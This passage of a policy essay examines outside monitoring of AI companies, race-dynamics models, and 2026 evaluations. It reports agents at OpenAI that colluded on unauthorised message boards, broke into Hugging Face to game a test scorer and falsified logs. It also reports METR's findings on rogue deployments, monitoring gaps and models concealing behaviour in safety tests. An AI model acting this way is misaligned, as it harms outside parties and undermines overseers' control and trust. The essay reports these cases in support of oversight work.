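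Antitrust law complicates monitoring that involves several competitors. American law prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers told each other their release dates and then both slowed down, a court might suspect a deal to limit customers' choice, even if the companies said they did it for safety. Sharing a newly discovered way for agents to escape a test environment would be easier to defend, since it helps other companies fix a flaw without telling them what a rival plans to sell.

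Independent evaluators could reduce the legal risk by publicly reporting whether each company had kept its own promises, without sharing its plans with the others. Merging companies already take similar precautions. GovAI notes that before a deal closes, they share competitively sensitive information only in "clean rooms", isolated physical or digital spaces where they log all access and let no material leave. These arrangements would not necessarily protect an explicit agreement to slow down together, so developers might need a government's permission to make one.

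### The shortage of evaluators

Even companies that welcome monitoring may struggle to find someone to do it. Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills for a system as demanding as the one Massachusetts has proposed. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask", though she did not think the problem insurmountable.

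Demand for independent AI evaluations is rising quickly. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that nearly 30 countries have supported a call for them, and that about three in four Californians said in a spring 2026 survey that the government should require tests of advanced models. Rules that make evaluators more trustworthy also reduce the number who qualify. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, would exclude any organisation that an AI company owns or governs, or that does other significant business with one. It also asks each company to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise.

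As a rough estimate, placing six evaluators permanently at each of six companies would take 36 people, and adding a second organisation of the same size at each company would bring the total to 72. That is under 2% of the roughly 5,000 technical staff that the leading AI companies are thought to employ. The shortage is therefore mainly of people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the developers, and who will do it for an organisation that may pay much less than a developer would.

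GovAI notes that until more people train for the work, embedding evaluators may take them away from research and from tests before release. In the outside investigation at OpenAI, the investigators had more work than they could handle and had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Shorter assessments with fewer people would be cheaper but less thorough.

The supply of evaluators can respond to demand. Apollo Research arranged its OpenAI pilot within months of starting to prepare for embedded work, and GovAI expects growing demand to attract more evaluators over time. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Transformer, the news site that published Irwin's article, that they were working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while independent organisations build capacity. But governments also struggle to hire, and state budgets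 are small. Recruitment won't solve everything either. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods auditors use to examine them.

### When the sceptics are right

The argument about state power depends mostly on how many people could build a dangerous model. As long as building one takes a large data centre and hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can monitor the few organisations able to do it and leave everyone else alone. If it ever takes only a few chips and a published algorithm, monitoring will either miss dangerous models or spread into private life, and the warnings about repression will be much harder to answer.

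Objections about cost are strongest against a system that makes companies of every size wait for approval from evaluators who lack the time or skill to examine what they approve, and weakest against requiring the richest developers to monitor their own agents properly and let outsiders check that they do. OpenAI had to spend heavily on security and interrupt its training anyway, after other organisations had suffered the attacks.

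## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

Monitoring can reveal who is ahead, and a developer that learns a rival is close behind may drop precautions to stay in front. Outside monitors would then help cause the accidents they were meant to prevent. This objection would apply even if monitoring were free and every official were honest. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modeled this risk mathematically in 2013, and later work has tested how much of their result holds in a more realistic race.

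### A race in which care costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill at building AI is fixed, but it can choose how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. The first team to finish switches its AI on, and either succeeds or causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
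|---|---|---|
| n | The number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability at building AI | Any value from 0 to µ, all equally likely |
| µ | The highest capability a team can have | Above 0; a high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners |
| s | The safety level a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place | 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster) |
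| Δ | The lead, or the gap in capability between the top two teams | 0 to µ |

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick (a Nash equilibrium).

The answer depends on what the teams know about one another's capabilities and their own. With no information, a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, each team knows every team's capability, which is roughly what full monitoring of progress would create.

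### Why a close race is dangerous when everyone can see it

Take two teams with public information. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team values that success at 1 − e. Or it can overtake. To make up for its weaker capability it has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and since its own success is worth 1, overtaking is worth almost exactly s − Δ. It will stay behind as long as

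(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. It therefore chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1:

s = min(1, Δ/e).

In the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader were more careful, the second team would overtake it. At a safety level of 0.6, for example, the second team's expected payoff would be 0.3 from staying behind and nearly 0.4 from overtaking. At 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can choose full safety and still win.

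The leader can take precautions only if it has a lead, because each unit of safety lowers its score by one unit. With a lead of 0.05, it can reach a safety level of only 0.1, and in an exact tie neither team takes any precautions. When enmity is lower, the leader can take more precautions with the same lead. A lead of 0.2 allows full safety at an enmity of 0.2, but leaves an 80% chance of disaster at an enmity of 1.

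Adding teams raises the risk, since the top two of five teams are usually closer together than the only two teams in a race. If µ and e are both 0.5, the average chance of disaster under public information is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. This is a problem for total research transparency, which would bring several developers nearly level and let each of them see that they were. However, the plan that recommends it would also limit how fast any of them could go.

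### What happens when teams know less

A team with no information cannot tell whether it is ahead. If it cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe. The gain and the loss are equal at s = µ/(en), again with a ceiling of 1.

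With private information, more capable teams take more care, because they will probably win without taking risks. For two teams, the safety level each chooses is s = c/(1 + e), up to full safety, where c is the team's capability and e is the enmity it faces. A team with a capability of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, however close its rival is.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, with an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

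| Highest possible capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Having no information is safest in every row, but nobody can choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to having none, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Frontier developers now test their models constantly and have a fair idea of their own progress. Monitoring can only change how much they know about one another, so the relevant comparison is between private and public information.

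On that comparison, the model supports secrecy less than its abstract suggests, though people usually cite it for the abstract's conclusion that information makes races more dangerous. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information until µ reaches about 1.67. Secrecy is always at least as safe as public information only at the maximum enmity, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

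Under private information, a team gambles when it is weak, so the winner has gambled only if both teams are weak. Under public information, the leader gambles when the second team is close. When µ is 4, both teams are weak enough to gamble in only 14% of races, but they are close enough for the leader to gamble in 23%. When µ is small, every team is weak, so under private information they all gamble.

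### A finish line that rewards the smallest lead

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 essay, argues that in a simple race of this kind the sudden jump from losing to winning drives teams to abandon safety. If two teams are level and one cuts its safety by a thousandth, its chance of winning rises from a half to one, while the added risk is negligible. The other team then has the same reason to cut by two thousandths, and the two can keep cutting until they have no safety left.

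The essay replaces the jump with a smooth chance of winning and derives a rule. A team should move effort from safety to speed only if

(proportional fall in the chance that its AI is safe) ÷ (proportional rise in its chance of winning) < (proportional loss if the rival wins).

Suppose a team could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a proportional rise of 2%, by letting its chance of building a safe AI fall from 80% to 76%, a proportional fall of 5%. The fall is 2.5 times the rise, so cutting safety would be worthwhile only if the loss from a rival's victory, on the right-hand side, were greater than 2.5. That loss can't exceed 1 unless the rival's victory would be worse than a disaster, so the team should not cut safety. If a small cut in safety instead made its chance of winning jump, the proportional rise would be far larger than the fall in safety, and the team should make the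 cut.

One reader of the essay argued that real races mostly lack such jumps, because nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still earn a great deal. Another thought the worst incentives came from companies getting money and staff for each small advance, in effect hundreds of times, which tempts them to neglect safety whether or not the race has a finish line. That seems a fair description of how AI companies raise money. If it is right, hiding companies' progress from one another would leave much of the temptation in place, since investors and customers would still reward each advance.

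### Decisiveness

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, build the smooth chance of winning into the original model. They have two states rather than n teams, and each state's performance is still its capability minus its safety. But better performance now only improves the odds:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance)).

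Here m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, each team is equally likely to win, regardless of performance. With a lead of 0.1, the better performer wins 62% of the time if m is 5, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, any lead again guarantees a win, and Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the leader's safety is once again min(1, Δ/e).

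When two states are tied, how safely they act depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Suppose both choose safety s. If one trims its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s, where e is enmity. Trimming also lowers its expected payoff by half the amount trimmed, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(e × m), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With an enmity of 0.5, both states take every precaution when m is 4 or less, but choose a safety level of 0.5 when m is 8 and 0.1 when m is 40. In the original model, the same tie led to certain disaster.

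Emery-Xu and colleagues find that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. Public information is the most dangerous of the three only when the race is highly decisive. When it is less decisive, states do better to reveal their capabilities than to keep them private. In an example where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, public and private information are equally dangerous when m is about 6.

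Openness has two opposite effects in their model. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. The second effect fades quickly as decisiveness falls, because a state that is almost level gains less by cutting corners. Under secrecy, a weak state keeps taking risks because it doesn't know how far behind it is. Openness can add little risk even in the limit of a perfectly decisive race, where the chance of disaster in that same example, under the original formulas, is about 49% whether information is private or public.

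They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption fits AI badly, because a trailing developer's model can also escape or help a terrorist. When the loser's carelessness matters too, each side gains less from its own care and so takes less care. With no information and an enmity of 0.5, sharing the responsibility equally lowers the chosen safety level by a quarter, unless the states were already well above the level needed for full safety. Rules that apply to every developer might solve this problem, but more openness would not.

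Several companies sell frontier models at once, which suggests that a small lead in AI development doesn't yet settle much. If AI takes over most AI research, however, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)*, which models countries deciding whether to stop developing superintelligence, leaves open how decisive a lead is. In its model, the frontrunner's chance of winning varies smoothly and approaches certainty only as technological uncertainty disappears.

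Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology nears completion and the remaining steps become clear. Disclosing companies' progress would then do more good early in the race than late, and a monitoring system designed now might later need to give rivals less information.

In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager offer evidence against the sharp finish line. Top AI laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which the original model would not predict. This evidence is dated, because developers later became more secretive, and safety spending alone doesn't show how much more they would have spent without rivals. The researchers also caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

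### Bombs, missiles and satellites

The race for the atomic bomb is the best-known example of how fear of a rival's progress can fuel a race. Before the first test, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations. The project's scientists showed that this was improbable, though some of them stayed worried until after the test. The government went ahead partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

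This only partly fits the idea that secrecy leads to haste. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it became apparent that Germany would lose the war. Fear of Germany had made the project less cautious, and learning that Germany had fallen behind did not reverse this. Large programmes are hard to slow once under way, and none of these models includes that effect.

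American estimates of Soviet missiles were further off. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by quickly building more of its own. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race. This is doubtful, because the United States kept building after it discovered the mistake and had produced more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

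In the space race, information about a rival seems to have intensified the competition. Each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but Washington underestimated the Soviet one, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. The Soviet Union then publicly demonstrated its progress by launching Sputnik in October 1957. The United States hurried its own programme, and its first launch attempt failed in December before another succeeded in January. The models predict this kind of rushing when public information reveals a close race, although a failed satellite launch is much less dangerous than the disasters they describe.

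Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa to illustrate the benefits of secrecy in a close race. South Africa began a nuclear weapons programme in 1971 and had assembled six bombs by 1990. It kept quiet about its progress, and no rival raced to match it. But South Africa hardly seems to have been close to the nuclear superpowers, and its neighbours might not have been able to race even if they had known. The researchers' example of a large and visible gap is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries without nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are, and have accepted inspections and peaceful nuclear technology instead of trying to catch up.

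The development of the atomic bomb also provides some evidence about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year of effort would achieve. Scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily and keeping its results secret.

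These cases show that governments misjudge their rivals badly and act on the misjudgement. They provide less evidence about the models' main prediction, which concerns safety. The record mostly covers how fast states built and how much they spent. Apart from Teller's fears, it contains little about which precautions they dropped. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose each case to illustrate one combination of information and closeness, so the four good fits are weaker evidence than they would be if the cases had been picked at random.

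### How AI developers react to each other

AI companies can respond to news of progress within days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company said its effort began on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It announced the solution a week later.

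The rumour may have redirected work rather than started it. Buckmaster, one of the outside mathematicians, told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem. He alleges that the team switched to the part he and a colleague had been studying only after it heard about their results.

The episode is good evidence that a leading developer watches for signs of progress elsewhere and reassigns people and compute in response, but it does not show that OpenAI took less care. The company was reacting to hearsay about mathematicians, not to a measurement of a competitor's models. Accurate monitoring might have prompted the same rush, or prevented it by showing that OpenAI had less catching up to do.

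A safety warning can also reveal a developer's progress to its rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and set up a project to help defenders repair their systems. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model good enough to find the flaws. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that OpenAI soon expanded a programme giving trusted users access to its own cybersecurity tools. However, that programme had been running since February, and the public record is not enough to establish whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

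Ding models a laboratory that finds proof of a hazard and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made a breakthrough and speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they publish less often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and a published warning leads the rival to speed up 61% of the time.

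If laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, that figure drops to 8%. The warnings then reduce accident risk more than six times as much, though still by only 0.16 percentage points in this example. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, and it supports telling the people who can repair a flaw before telling everyone else.

Paying laboratories to issue public warnings can increase the risk of an accident in Ding's model. A larger reward leads to more warnings, but it also makes each warning more likely to prompt a rival to accelerate. In the example, a large enough reward makes the rival accelerate every time, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk, because a laboratory that shares in the harm from an accident will publish only when the help to defenders outweighs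 the danger from a faster rival.

### Knowing whether a rival keeps its word

All the models so far concern what rivals know or can infer about each other's capability. A monitor can also report how much care a company takes, or whether it is keeping a promise to slow down. This information can sustain an agreement that would otherwise collapse.

In the two-team race with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The expected payoffs are then 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the second team. If both teams promised full safety and kept to it, the leader would keep its lead and win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the second team could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader can foresee this, so it won't rely on the promise. Publishing the teams' capabilities would not solve this, since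 both teams already know them.

Suppose a monitor catches the cheating with probability q, early enough for the leader to drop its own precautions and return both teams to the original race. The second team then gets 0.8 if it escapes notice and 0.2 if it is caught. On average, cheating is worth 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, which is no better than honesty once q reaches one half. A monitor that misses half of all violations could therefore sustain the agreement. A monitor with the invented 0.21 chance of success used earlier could not, because cheating would still be worth about 0.67.

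The heads of AI companies describe their own position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model how quickly rivals need to learn of each other's decisions to stop. Two firms develop a technology that may destroy both their businesses, and each can stop permanently at any time. Each would like to stop if the other does, but learns of the other's decision only after a delay. If the delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. That outcome is impossible when each firm learns immediately that the other has stopped.

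In one of their examples, the danger is extreme, averaging one disaster per period of racing. News of a rival's progress can then be delayed by an average of up to 15 periods before endless racing becomes an equilibrium. At 0.6 disasters per period, their formula reduces that limit to seven periods, because firms that are less afraid of disaster need to learn of a rival's progress sooner.

When trust is low, faster news about a rival can make cooperation harder. Two firms that each suspect the other might never stop can still agree to stop on the same date. But quick detection tempts each to wait and see whether the other has stopped, because it would find out soon. If both wait, neither stops. For example, if each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, the agreement fails once the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 periods. Cooperation becomes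 possible again below about 0.6 periods, when a firm that stops first can count on a willing rival to follow almost immediately. Partial improvements in monitoring could therefore do more harm than none, but only if firms have no other way to commit themselves.

A second model fits the current proposals more closely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms choose how fast to develop AI, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable model gets ahead of safety research. The firms can agree to advance only as fast as safety research does. But each firm's models stay hidden until release, so a firm can break the agreement unnoticed until then. If safety research moves at half of the firms' top speed and models stay hidden for six months, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. At intermediate levels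 of risk, the agreement holds only if the hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten it.

In that model, checking whether a firm has kept to the agreed speed requires measuring how capable its internal models are, so an evaluator learns about both compliance and capability from the same measurements. It could still publish only whether the firm had kept its promise, without saying how far ahead or behind the firm was. Anthropic's redactions of progress data from METR's October assessment had a related purpose. A report that the firm had broken its promise would tell rivals that it was pulling ahead, and might restart the race. But the prospect of that reaction gives the firm its reason to keep the promise.

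Fudenberg and Koh find that transparency cannot keep firms to the safe pace when they think the risk is low compared with the profits from racing. Such firms will race however short the hidden period is, because each would do so even if it knew that its rival had slowed down.

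## What outside monitors have found inside AI companies

Any agreement to slow AI development depends on outsiders being able to find out what companies are doing with their unreleased models. In 2026, evaluators tried to do this at several companies that had agreed to it. They found problems the companies had missed and helped explain one serious attack. It is much harder to tell whether this made anyone safer.

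### Four companies and a questionnaire

The broadest attempt so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was published in May 2026 and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether the AI agents in use inside these companies between February 16 and March 16, 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission.

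Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also answered a questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before it appeared but had no right to approve it. OpenAI did have that right over METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

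METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it drew on and what it found.

| | Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | What could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, and the companies' accounts of how they used agents | They could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if the results were cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent. |
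| Motive | Would they attempt something harmful? | Incidents that companies had reported publicly or privately, cheating in METR's own tests, and the incentives that training creates | They routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish a hard task. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. |
| Opportunity | Could an attempt get past the safeguards? | Details of the models' design, the companies' monitoring, and a live test at Anthropic | The models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so reading that reasoning was likely to work. The monitoring caught many harmful acts, but its quality varied and it had gaps. |

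METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

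METR learned that none of the four companies' best models could do long chains of step-by-step reasoning outside the text they write. Some of the evidence was already public, but this is probably the most valuable new fact. If a model could do long, complicated thinking without writing it down, monitors that read its reasoning would miss the part that mattered. An outsider would struggle to rule this out by querying the model, because it depends on how the company built the model.

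However, METR had to rely partly on what the companies told it about this. Cotra, who worked on the assessment, writes in Planned Obsolescence that all four said they did not use such designs. METR also had to settle its questions in advance, and one of her footnotes suggests how much this could matter. Many AI companies have said they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, since that could teach a model to write what looks good. Several have since reported that they trained on it by accident. If METR had asked one of those companies before the company noticed the mistake, an honest answer would have been wrong. An evaluator with access to the training code might have caught the error.

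The terms of the exercise also limit what readers can conclude from it. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it lost some interesting supporting details to unflagged redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR disclosed all this and explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. One reader replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

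METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the terms is a reason to take those conclusions seriously. But the report gives an average picture of four companies, so a regulator could not tell from it which had the worst monitoring. It was also about nine weeks out of date when it was published.

### How people learned of the Hugging Face attack

Two months after METR published that assessment, agents inside OpenAI did something close to what METR had described. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, worked together on ways to cheat, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

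| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training at OpenAI begin using message boards that nobody has authorised |
| June 26 | A model gains administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, for the first time according to the company |
| July 8 | Agents taking the ExploitGym test set up their main message board |
| July 11 | Hundreds of agents turn to attacking Hugging Face |
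| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raises an alert about unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
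| July 29 | Outside investigators arrive at OpenAI |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |

Outside evaluators played no part in discovering the AI attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced it, and OpenAI took another four days to connect it with its own test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. METR had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, on June 26, the day an OpenAI model first gained administrator access.

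### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Cotra worked with a METR colleague and a Redwood researcher on the study, which they describe in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

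The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined mainly because it might help the group and they tended to help their "peers".

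The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers to the test, as many people had assumed. The investigators found that the agents could already produce those answers within hours of meeting on the board. But the agents expected the scorer to check whether they had reached each answer by the permitted route. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

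If the agents had been after the answers, locking the answers away might have solved the problem. But they were trying to pass impossible tasks and satisfy a strict examiner who did not exist, so OpenAI also has to ask why so many of its agents would rather break into another company than report that a task could not be done. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. The public also learned more from the investigators, who quoted some of the agents' real messages. OpenAI's account contained none of these messages, and Forlini found it notably less technical than the one Hugging Face had published.

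The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, to fool the scorer rather than any human. About 7% of the records contained small falsifications. All the falsifications the investigators noticed were obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out more careful ones. As agents improve, anyone who monitors them by reading logs will have to worry more about falsification.

### What the investigators could not examine

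OpenAI first provided records of about 285 agents. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, it supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators estimate that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

But they could not run the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers too. Nor could they search OpenAI's systems for themselves, and had to ask for each set of data they wanted. Their questions also left out a good deal:

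- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs would be enough;
- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- how agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for incidents like the one they are investigating. For the most thorough inquiries, METR would also like experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

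Many of the records ran to millions of words, so the investigators used AI agents to read them. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but doubted that they would have caught any. Using a model to check its own conduct is a poor arrangement, but the investigators could not have come close to finishing in time without AI help.

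OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future.

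### A rough check on METR's forecast

The attack offers a rough test of METR's conclusions from May. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so this was not quite a rogue deployment, but for days they pursued a project that no human had approved or knew about. Once its monitoring tool raised the alert, OpenAI needed only about a day to find evidence of what had happened, which fits METR's view that agents could not hide from an active investigation. The agents' aim also fits METR's conclusions, since they were trying to pass a test rather than gain lasting power.

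The attack involved 700 agents, which fits less well with METR's view that small rogue deployments were plausible. METR had also found agents weak at stealth, but these agents needed little of it because the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the test. Assessing what agents can do therefore only partly predicts what will happen, because the outcome also depends on whether the company has its best safeguard switched on.

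METR's warning was timely but did not prevent the attack. The earlier escapes that OpenAI noticed but did not act on happened only days after METR's report.

### Tests of the companies' own monitoring

Outsiders have twice tested the software that a company uses to watch its own agents. A METR researcher did this at Anthropic in March 2026, after a member of Anthropic's staff suggested it. He tested only some of the company's monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that, according to GovAI, Anthropic had not known about. METR thought that models of that time would find these gaps very hard to exploit, because they had to plan in text, while a human tester can plan in private. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes.

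METR announced in October that the second test, a pilot exercise at OpenAI, had uncovered several new vulnerabilities there (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

Both tests found gaps, even though both companies had capable people working on monitoring and good reason to want it to work. Companies that have never had such a test probably have gaps too. How much the tests improved monitoring is less certain. OpenAI had its own reasons to extend its monitoring after the July attack, and Forlini reports that it announced broader visibility across its research environment in August, two months before METR published its findings.

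### Government tests before release

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart began testing models before release earlier than any outside monitor began working inside the companies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, OpenAI said that it had worked with both institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It also said that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", so the company decides which findings to report.

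METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation cites an AISI report on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber tests as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Callahan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, writes that AISI, METR and Apollo Research all found signs of GPT-5.6 reasoning about safety tests and concealing its behaviour in them. This is a secondhand account on a small news site, but its main objection is sound. A government that clears a model because it behaved well in a test is assuming that it behaves the same way elsewhere.

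According to Callahan, the American government approved the model despite these findings. Refusing approval would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened inside OpenAI and mostly involved a model the company never meant to release.

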